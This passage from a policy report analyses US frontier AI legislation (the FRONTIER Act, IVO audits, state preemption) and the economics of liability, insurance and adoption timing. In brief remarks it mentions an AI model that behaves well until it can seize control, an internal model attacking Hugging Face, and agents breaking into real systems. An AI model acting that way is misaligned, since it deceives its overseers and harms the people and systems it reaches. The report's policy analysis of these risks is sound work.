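In return, the draft would for three years have preempted, or overridden, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these included the three frontier laws and California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. States could still have regulated the use of AI. Two industry associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, was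 among the critics of its preemption clause. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

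### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then divided the draft. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills with most of its contents in July, while the safety rules became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the single revenue test with tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

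| | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use |
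| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, over the same period | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

Revenue and spending totals include those of affiliates. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold $60 million of services in three years would be large under this bill, but not under the state laws. If it had sold nothing, it would be outside both. The official in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the official could not extend the bill by regulation to a start-up with a cheap, dangerous model.

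Registration here is a yearly filing that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without one, but the government cannot refuse a filing because the model looks dangerous. The penalty for operating without a filing is $10,000 a day.

The yearly audit checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, whereas an IVO can also object that the framework is too weak. The auditor and the developer cannot hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

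IVOs face stricter rules. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. At least every six months, an IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. Officials can order an extra assessment to check the findings. An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good incentive to report weaknesses, although it might also lead them to list many trivial ones.

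The bill takes away another incentive for IVOs to be careful. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms would accept the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. With it, the main penalty for carelessness is losing the licence, which depends on the government finding out.

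An IVO also has to apply a strange standard, under which safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $500 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. For loss of control, nobody can estimate the probability this comparison requires.

If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer has two weeks to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not require the developer to make the corrections, though regulations might. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies fix such shortcomings before a catastrophe is imminent.

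An IVO that discovers an imminent danger of catastrophe must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In response to such a danger, the Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and then for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. The Secretary can do this without first persuading a judge, which Anthropic's draft bill would require. Apart from constitutional claims, the courts can review only a final order. A suspension order normally also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

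For most other breaches, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day. That is far more than the state laws allow for a long breach, but if a developer gained $600 million from a single continuing violation, the violation would have to last 600 days before the fines matched the gain.

The bill assigns nearly all the administration to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, points out that the bill creates the office only through a single line in the definitions. The main sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment, yet the bill authorises no budget beyond fees to run the register. It also omits the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, so *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*,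 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. But an employee who reported an incident could lose their job, as another online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes.

### State preemption and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its preemption would have no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the sponsors intend to preempt some of them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Laws that apply to everyone would remain,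 so California could probably continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI.

Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the sponsors are right about existing laws, California's duty to follow a framework could lapse months before its federal replacement began. A short amendment could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one starts.

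According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a combined bill that the House could vote on in December. The midterms changed his position. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan spent November reworking the bill and may go ahead without him because he had not agreed to the changes. Her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

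Under that version, federal law would set a minimum and Illinois could keep its audits wherever they were stricter. Developers would lose the single set of national rules that makes federal legislation attractive to them, and officials or courts would have to decide which of two differently worded duties is "less stringent". For example, a yearly audit by any competent firm is hard to rank against a review every six months by a licensed firm if the yearly audit goes deeper.

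By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. Bills still pending when the new Congress convenes in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal audit law in 2027 will therefore probably need Republican support, and Republicans may ask for broader preemption in return.

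## Safety rules before harm or liability after it

Instead of requiring licences, audits or safety standards, a legislature could let developers decide how careful to be and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches and identifies four factors that determine which works better:

- Knowledge: whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk.
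- Ability to pay: whether the injurer could pay for all the harm.
- Chance of a lawsuit: whether anybody would sue.
- Administrative costs: what each system costs to run.

Liability suits a minor car accident on most of these counts. The driver knows more than any official about the state of the road, the victim knows who caused the crash, and the driver or an insurer can pay. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on activities that lead to typical lawsuits of this kind, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

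Frontier developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to favour liability, though the case is less clear than it is for drivers. A developer knows how it trained its model, what the tests found and what its engineers worry about, and under liability it can act on this without first convincing an official. But developers don't understand their models well either, and officials sometimes know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a terrorist group is trying to grow a particular virus, which would make a model's help with that virus more dangerous than its developer realises.

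Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of that harm. A developer with $100 billion can compensate the victims of a $50 million data breach, but not those of a pandemic, so this factor favours liability for moderate harms and safety rules for catastrophes.

The chance of a lawsuit varies too. A company may find evidence in its own records that a developer's agent broke into its servers. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Each victim may also lose too little to sue. These obstacles favour safety rules over liability for much of the misuse of models.

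Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts do nothing until somebody sues, while a government has to pay inspectors every year. But the saving is small when there are so few frontier developers to inspect. The Great American AI Act draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that would have licensed verifiers, and litigation over a catastrophe with thousands of victims could cost more.

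### Harm larger than the developer's assets

An injurer is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Any company is judgment-proof against a large enough harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer responsible has assets of $100 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. The expected yearly savings are:

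- for society, 0.8% × $1 trillion = $8 billion
- for the developer, 0.8% × $100 billion = $0.8 billion

The precaution is worth four times its cost to society, but a developer that considers only its own finances will not take it.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes the general problem. An injurer chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

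*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min{*h*, *y*}

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* the chance that somebody sues, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The term min{*h*, *y*} means whichever is smaller. In the example, the precaution pays for the developer only if *q* × min{*h*, *y*} is above $250 billion. If victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a successful claim, the developer would need assets of more than $500 billion. A developer that investors value at $1 trillion might seem rich enough, but much of that value is expected future profit, which the same catastrophe could wipe out.

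Limited assets also encourage care slightly by making it cheaper, since money spent on care is money that victims could otherwise have claimed. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this effect matters little when the accident is improbable. In the example, it is worth only 0.2% × $2 billion, or $4 million a year. Trout also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in practice.

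Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that liability can even make a developer in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to owe $30 billion for an accident. Its owners will get nothing unless it quickly earns more than $20 billion. It could rush out a model that has a 30% chance of earning $40 billion and a 70% chance of causing another $20 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep $20 billion, and if it fails, they are no worse off. They therefore have reason to take the gamble, even though society loses $2 billion on average.

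### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Ramakrishnan says negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers now.

Strict liability can deter a judgment-proof developer less than negligence does. If a court would find the developer in the example negligent without the $2 billion precaution and careful with it, then under negligence the precaution would remove the developer's whole expected liability of $1 billion a year (1% of $100 billion). Under strict liability it would remove only $0.8 billion, because the developer would still have to pay if the catastrophe happened anyway. The $2 billion precaution isn't worth it to the developer under either rule, but an equally effective one that cost $0.9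 billion would be worth it under negligence and not under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan gives a starker example. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. But if a jury would blame the developer for any trillion-dollar disaster, however careful it had been, negligence would have the same weakness.

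The law professor Gabriel Weil supports strict liability, and Ramakrishnan discusses two of his arguments. One is that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer should have taken, and for some unexpected behaviour no such precaution exists. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as negligent. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, a judge said that people should not play cricket there if they could not do so without substantial risk.

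Weil's other argument is that a victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which is hard when nobody can say what another month of testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. He would also let a victim reach the jury just by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, as when it encourages a user to commit suicide. This seems a good compromise, since the developer could still avoid paying by proving that it had been careful.

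Strict liability may also keep useful models off the market. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would earn its developer $200 million, save other people $2 billion by helping them fix the flaws, and help attackers do an expected $500 million of damage. Releasing it would bring society a net gain of $1.7 billion. Under strict liability the developer would lose $300 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence it could release the model if it expected a court to find the release reasonable because of the benefits.

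American courts would be slow to impose strict liability because they generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second condition is a mistake because it exempts common activities, however dangerous they are. Under that condition, the case for strict liability for AI would weaken in court as more companies built dangerous models. A legislature could solve this problem by specifying in a statute that strict liability applies to the activity.

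The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, proposes product liability, which combines strict liability with rules that resemble negligence. Its model state bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in an early ruling. But Ramakrishnan notes that product liability depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover many harms from stolen weights or from models that developers use only internally. It might therefore not have covered the internal model's attack on Hugging Face.

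### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer with $100 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so liability alone does too little to deter it from risking a catastrophe that large. Weil would make up for this after smaller accidents. If a developer's model caused harm that the developer could pay for but that might easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the risk of the larger harm.

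In the example, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe leaves $9 billion of expected harm a year that the developer would never pay for. Suppose near misses have a 10% yearly chance. The damages for each would have to be

1% × ($1 trillion − $100 billion) / 10% = $90 billion

If the $2 billion precaution also cut the chance of a near miss to 2%, it would save the developer $7.2 billion a year in expected punitive damages. Adding the $0.8 billion from before gives $8 billion, exactly the benefit to society, so the developer would take the precaution.

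The result depends on near misses being fairly common. If the yearly chance of a near miss without the precaution were 2%, the damages would have to be $450 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. If there were no near misses, nobody would pay punitive damages. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to take control might cause no near misses beforehand.

Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to causing a catastrophe. Punitive damages face a constitutional limit in the United States, where the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation, so an accident that caused $10 million in harm would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. A developer facing a $90 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

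On the other hand, near-miss damages could deter a catastrophe that would destroy the courts, because the developer would pay before it happened. The damages in the example would have to rise to $100 billion, since the developer would pay nothing after the catastrophe. That is everything the developer has, so the method would fail if the harm were any larger or near misses were any rarer.

### Compulsory insurance

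Insurance could make a developer pay for risk every year, even if no accident happened. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion, the expected claims would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $2 billion with it. If the premium matched expected claims, the precaution would lower it by $8 billion a year, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. With cover of $250 billion, the saving would just equal the cost of the precaution. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, because a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against losses it would never pay.

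But insurance can also make a company less careful, since somebody else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only under two conditions:

1. Something already makes companies take too little care, such as judgment-proofness, a race for market share or overconfidence.
2. Insurers do enough to prevent accidents to outweigh the moral hazard that they create.

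Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices, make it bear part of each loss or refuse to cover it. How well they do this depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. Trout expects the best results for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do less to discipline the company in those cases. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, but others have charged too little to win business or encouraged clients to hide information.

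Trout recommends a narrow mandate for a few major developers, limited to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insured, would provide the cover. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company that it owned itself, since the money at risk would still be its own. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but says it did not fund the research.)

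Insurance has an advantage over near-miss damages when a harm gives no warning, because the insurer can charge for the risk before anything goes wrong. But the insurer would have no past losses to calculate the premium from, and if it could not tell whether a precaution worked, it would have no reason to offer a discount for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually insist on capping what they may owe, and might be unable to insure risks of such uncertain size.

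Insurance would fail more completely in a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. If insurers expected nobody to be left to make a claim, competition would push the price of covering that outcome towards zero, and the premium would give the developer no reason to prevent the worst harm. Trout also limits the case for insurance to accidents, because no insurer will cover a criminal against the costs of a deliberate attack.

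### Liability that rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, which suggests a graded scheme. A developer might be liable only for negligence if its system had one or two of these properties, and strictly liable if it had all three. This would encourage developers to build less dangerous systems. A company selling a medical adviser, for example, could avoid strict liability by making the system unable to act without supervision.

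A stricter standard does not give the developer more money to pay damages, though. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer under strict liability would still save only $0.8 billion by taking the precaution. Grading helps with a harm that comes without warning if the developer can pay and is willing to avoid the riskier design beforehand, but it does not help with a harm so severe that no court survives to hear the case.

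A legislature could make more money available to victims by imposing joint and several liability, which would let a victim collect the full amount from any one of the liable businesses. The Future of Life Institute bill would authorise this among the businesses behind a harmful model. If a developer with $100 billion and a partner with $300 billion were both liable, victims could recover up to $400 billion, which is still well short of $1 trillion. The partner would also have a reason to check the developer's safety before working with it, though some useful partners might refuse to take the risk.

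### A model of liability for AI products

Economists have begun to study liability for AI directly. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products that can partly operate by themselves, such as self-driving vehicles. The producer chooses how autonomous to make the product and how to invest in safety research. Failures can hurt third parties in ordinary accidents, and the AI may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical.

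They find that making producers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if it discourages research. If the research reduces AI's general risk, a well-designed liability rule can produce efficient levels of autonomy and balanced research. If the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot achieve full efficiency. In a later abstract, apparently for a revised version of the paper, Chen adds that regulations limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability in that case.

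The difference probably arises because extra damages for ordinary accidents reward research that prevents those accidents. They encourage research that makes both minor crashes and disasters rarer, but not research that prevents only disasters. Near-miss damages have the same weakness if precautions against catastrophes don't also prevent smaller accidents.

The model supports regulation of extreme risks, but it assumes that full liability for them is impractical. It is therefore better evidence about what follows from this limit than about whether the limit exists. The claim that regulation "can perform better" also doesn't mean that every regulation will. A real authority would still have to work out which systems carried the extreme risk and how to reduce it.

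### The case for liability

Liability has advantages for harms that developers can pay for. It gives developers a reason to use what they know, including what they would never tell an inspector. Officials don't have to forecast which harms a new model will cause, because a court can examine what happened. Negligence law also covers many new harms without a new statute.

In a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager, for example, his estate claims that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him to kill himself and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Whichever side is right, the lawsuit has made claims about the company's internal decisions public without requiring a new law about chatbots and suicide.

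Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts may be harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, because many judges in different states decide the cases. Liability can also reward a developer for doing more than a regulation requires.

However, a case may take years to reach judgment, and most end in settlements that create no precedent for other developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn of a winner's curse, in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that underestimate the danger. If ten developers assess the same risky model and one wrongly considers it safe, that one releases it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter such a company, because it doesn't expect to cause harm.

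Liability may also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, because its findings could help somebody sue. An internal report can show that a risk was real and that the company knew about it, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Liability can also affect how developers release models. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's records may help a victim prove that an attacker used it. Publishing the weights makes this harder to prove, which gives the developer a reason to choose what may be the more dangerous option. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a court can hold an unreasonable release against the developer.

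### Using both

Shavell's model shows how rules and liability can make up for each other's weaknesses. The regulator knows the average danger but not how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all companies. This makes the safer companies spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its precautions to the harm it could cause, but spends too little on them if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm.

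In an invented example of how the two combine, one developer could cause $100 million of harm and another $4.9 billion. A developer that spends *x* million dollars on care has a 1/*x* chance of an accident. In the first case below, both developers could pay for all the harm, but victims have only a 64% chance of suing. In the second, victims always sue, but each developer has only $900 million. The total cost is spending on care plus expected harm.

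| Case and policy | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal in both cases | $10 million | $70 million | $160 million |
| Best single standard alone, both cases | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| **64% chance of a lawsuit:** liability alone | $8 million | $56 million | $164 million |
| **64% chance of a lawsuit:** liability and a $10 million standard | $10 million | $56 million | $163.5 million |
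| **Assets of $900 million:** liability alone | $10 million | $30 million | $213 million |
| **Assets of $900 million:** liability and a $50 million standard | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |

When liability gives developers slightly too little incentive to take care, the best policy is a low standard plus liability. The standard makes the safer developer more careful, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous one do much more than the standard requires. When the developers' assets are small compared with the harm, the best policy is a high standard, and adding liability doesn't help. Both situations can apply to the same frontier developer, because it may be able to pay for the damage from a data breach but not from a pandemic.

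The model makes regulation look more effective than it may be in practice, because it assumes that every company has to meet the standard before it can operate. An authority may miss violations, and liability can punish some of those. Safety rules also help courts decide what reasonable care requires, and courts treat a breach of a rule as strong evidence of negligence.

High-risk industries often face both safety regulation and liability. In the United States, regulators review drugs and medical devices before sale, and patients can still bring product liability claims, according to Lawfare. Van der Merwe and colleagues see the same pattern in aviation, nuclear power and food production. They would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one, but they would keep liability even under a strong regulator.

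Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures improve liability by making a developer that causes harm owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the problem, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive, and personal liability would matter even if the company was bankrupt. But neither the company nor a director with $50 million could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Ramakrishnan concludes that independent parties must have the legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

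### Whether compliance should be a defence

A developer that follows every safety rule may still have to pay if its model hurts somebody. By default, American courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A legislature can change this, and proposed certification schemes such as Ball's would limit lawsuits against developers that meet a standard.

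A complete defence would give developers more certainty and spare them from having to satisfy both an agency and a jury. But it would remove the reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a developer has complied with every rule and then discovers that a further $5 million check would prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would run the check, but one protected by the defence would save $5 million by skipping it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this could stop safety practices from improving while people still understand the risks poorly.

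The case for treating compliance as a defence to liability is stronger if an expert authority has examined the particular danger and approved the precautions. It is much weaker under a law like California's SB 53, which lets developers write most of their own safety frameworks. If following its own framework were a complete defence, a developer could limit its liability by promising less.

A partial defence could protect a developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate victims. The defence could also exclude harm from dangers that the developer knew about and hid from the regulator. Under such a defence, the developer in the example would still have a reason to run the $5 million check. If a catastrophe caused harm far beyond the developer's assets, even a complete defence would change little, because the developer could pay for only a small part of that harm.

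## Legislating early or waiting to learn

A legislature that acts before AGI exists may address the wrong danger, but one that waits for evidence may find the technology too widespread to change. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument runs as follows:

1. While a technology is new, people can still change its course fairly easily.
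2. At that stage, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so.
3. The effects become clear as the technology spreads.
4. By then, people and businesses depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.
5. Therefore society has either the power to control the technology or the knowledge to control it well, but not both at once.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the argument to assumptions about time, knowledge and power. None of them fits AGI perfectly.

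Although governments can find the few frontier developers and, in principle, steer them, even a young technology can be hard to steer. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that Collingridge saw competition between firms or countries as an obstacle because competitors try to improve one path and stop exploring others.

The claim that harms cannot be known early is too strong for some dangers. AI agents have already broken into real systems, and evaluators can test whether a new model is better at doing so. The claim fits loss of control better. Collingridge also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid big mistakes. He studied high-rise housing, nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and found that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.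 Frontier data centres have at least the last three of these features, so a legislature can expect difficulty changing course later even if it cannot yet identify the harm.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects usually become visible as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. This describes pollution from cars well, but an AI catastrophe might give much less warning.

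How hard it is to change course later depends on how the developer released the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, although customers who had reorganised their work around it would suffer, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Collingridge's description of late control as "costly and slow" assumes that control is still possible, which it would not be after a permanent loss of control.

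For ordinary harms, there are good reasons both to act early and to wait. Waiting is much less attractive for an irreversible catastrophe, because anything learned from it would come too late to use. This supports acting early, but not any particular law.

Some critics consider Collingridge's division between early and late too simple, because people can also shape a technology midway through its development. AI models arrive in generations, and regulators can use tests of one generation to inform the rules for the next. This makes the dilemma less severe if weaker models show signs of the dangers that stronger ones will pose.

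### A model in which time reveals the danger

Economists have studied the related problem of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their models, "waiting" means holding back use. Without legislation, companies choose the speed of adoption and may not hold back by themselves, so a legislature that wants society to wait in this sense usually has to legislate early.

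Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, set up their model as follows:

1. The economy has many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster.
2. There is some chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster strikes at an unknown date, and every sector still using the technology then suffers continuing damage.
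3. After the disaster, sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but each has some chance of being stuck with the new one.
4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. They learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × *L*

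Here *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is harmful. If it is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike, *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and *L* is the long-run loss to a stuck sector.

The left side grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and *μ* falls as years pass without a disaster. Sectors therefore adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back. Gradual adoption brings some of the benefits early and delays adoption in the most vulnerable sectors until the danger looks small.

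In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of harm has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

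If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays adoption, even though it makes the technology better, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At their discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 billion a year and continues forever has a present value of about $71 billion if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 billion if it grows by 3.8%. A short delay also matters less when the technology grows quickly, because more of its value lies in the distant future. Faster growth can call for more adoption at first, because the new technology soon becomes much better than the old one, but after a certain date it always calls for less.

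*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that faster growth calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Proportional damage is a reasonable assumption for a model that helps hackers, since a more capable model can do more harm. It is less convincing for exam cheating, where a better model may add little once an ordinary one can write the essay.

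The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations and should not guide policy directly. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% figure by taking a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI researchers and doubling it to allow for lesser harms. The model works only if the technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, so with these numbers it cannot represent an AGI that raises output by 10% a year.

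### Taxes and restrictions on sectors

A company that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms.

A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the company ignores. Suppose a stuck sector would cause damage worth three times its output after a disaster, and the company would bear a third of that damage. With the numbers above, the initial tax is about 71% of the sector's output when the technology improves by 2.6% a year. At 3.8% a year, the tax is five times the sector's output, which amounts to a ban. The tax should eventually fall if society becomes confident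 about safety faster than the technology's growth increases the potential damage.

Setting a separate tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of each one. A single tax for all sectors needs less information and slows adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. It can produce the best result only if the sectors that would harm society most are also those whose companies would lose most.

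The alternative is to bar AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. A law might allow AI agents in advertising now but keep them out of power stations until 2035. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some restriction of this kind is better than no regulation, and find that combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. Such a law resembles the use-based rules for hospitals and lenders and has the same limit, since banning agents from power stations does not stop an agent at an advertising firm from attacking one.

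### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on people learning about the danger even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real danger equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If a tenth of the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 10% chance that society finds out in time for the second period.

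Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 in each period but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes harm of 52 in each period. The expected result is a loss of 0.4 a period, so a society that could learn nothing would refuse it. If society can withdraw the technology, however, it should adopt it everywhere at once, because a pause would delay learning whether the technology is harmful as well as delaying any harm. Society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but it then knows whether the technology is harmful and has an 80% chance of gaining 10 in the second, for a total expected gain of 7.6.

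The answer is more moderate if adoption is irreversible. Without discounting, the best first step in this example is to adopt the technology in about 48% of the economy, which is more than this pessimistic society would adopt if it could not learn. If the harm were 45 instead of 52, a society that could not learn would expect to gain 1 in each period and would adopt the technology everywhere, while a society that can learn should start with about 57%.

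Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal the danger without any adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best amount of adoption in the first period, compared with no learning.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | More adoption | Less if society would otherwise adopt; more if it would otherwise refuse, unless the odds are very bad |
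| **Learning in the lab** | No change | Less if society would otherwise adopt; no change if it would otherwise refuse |

Gans confirms the case for delay when an optimistic society faces an irreversible choice, but shows that it fails when people can learn only by using the technology and can easily stop using it.

### A two-period example

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. A technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if society deploys it everywhere. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case full deployment also causes a one-time, irreversible loss of 100. A trial on a tenth of users brings a tenth of the gain and risks a tenth of the loss.

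| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere now | 10 − 20% × 100 = −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait, and time alone reveals any danger | 0 | 80% × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0, because deploying would still lose 10 on average | 0 |
| Run a 10% trial that reveals any danger | 1 − 20% × 10 = −1 | 80% × 10 = 8 | 7 |

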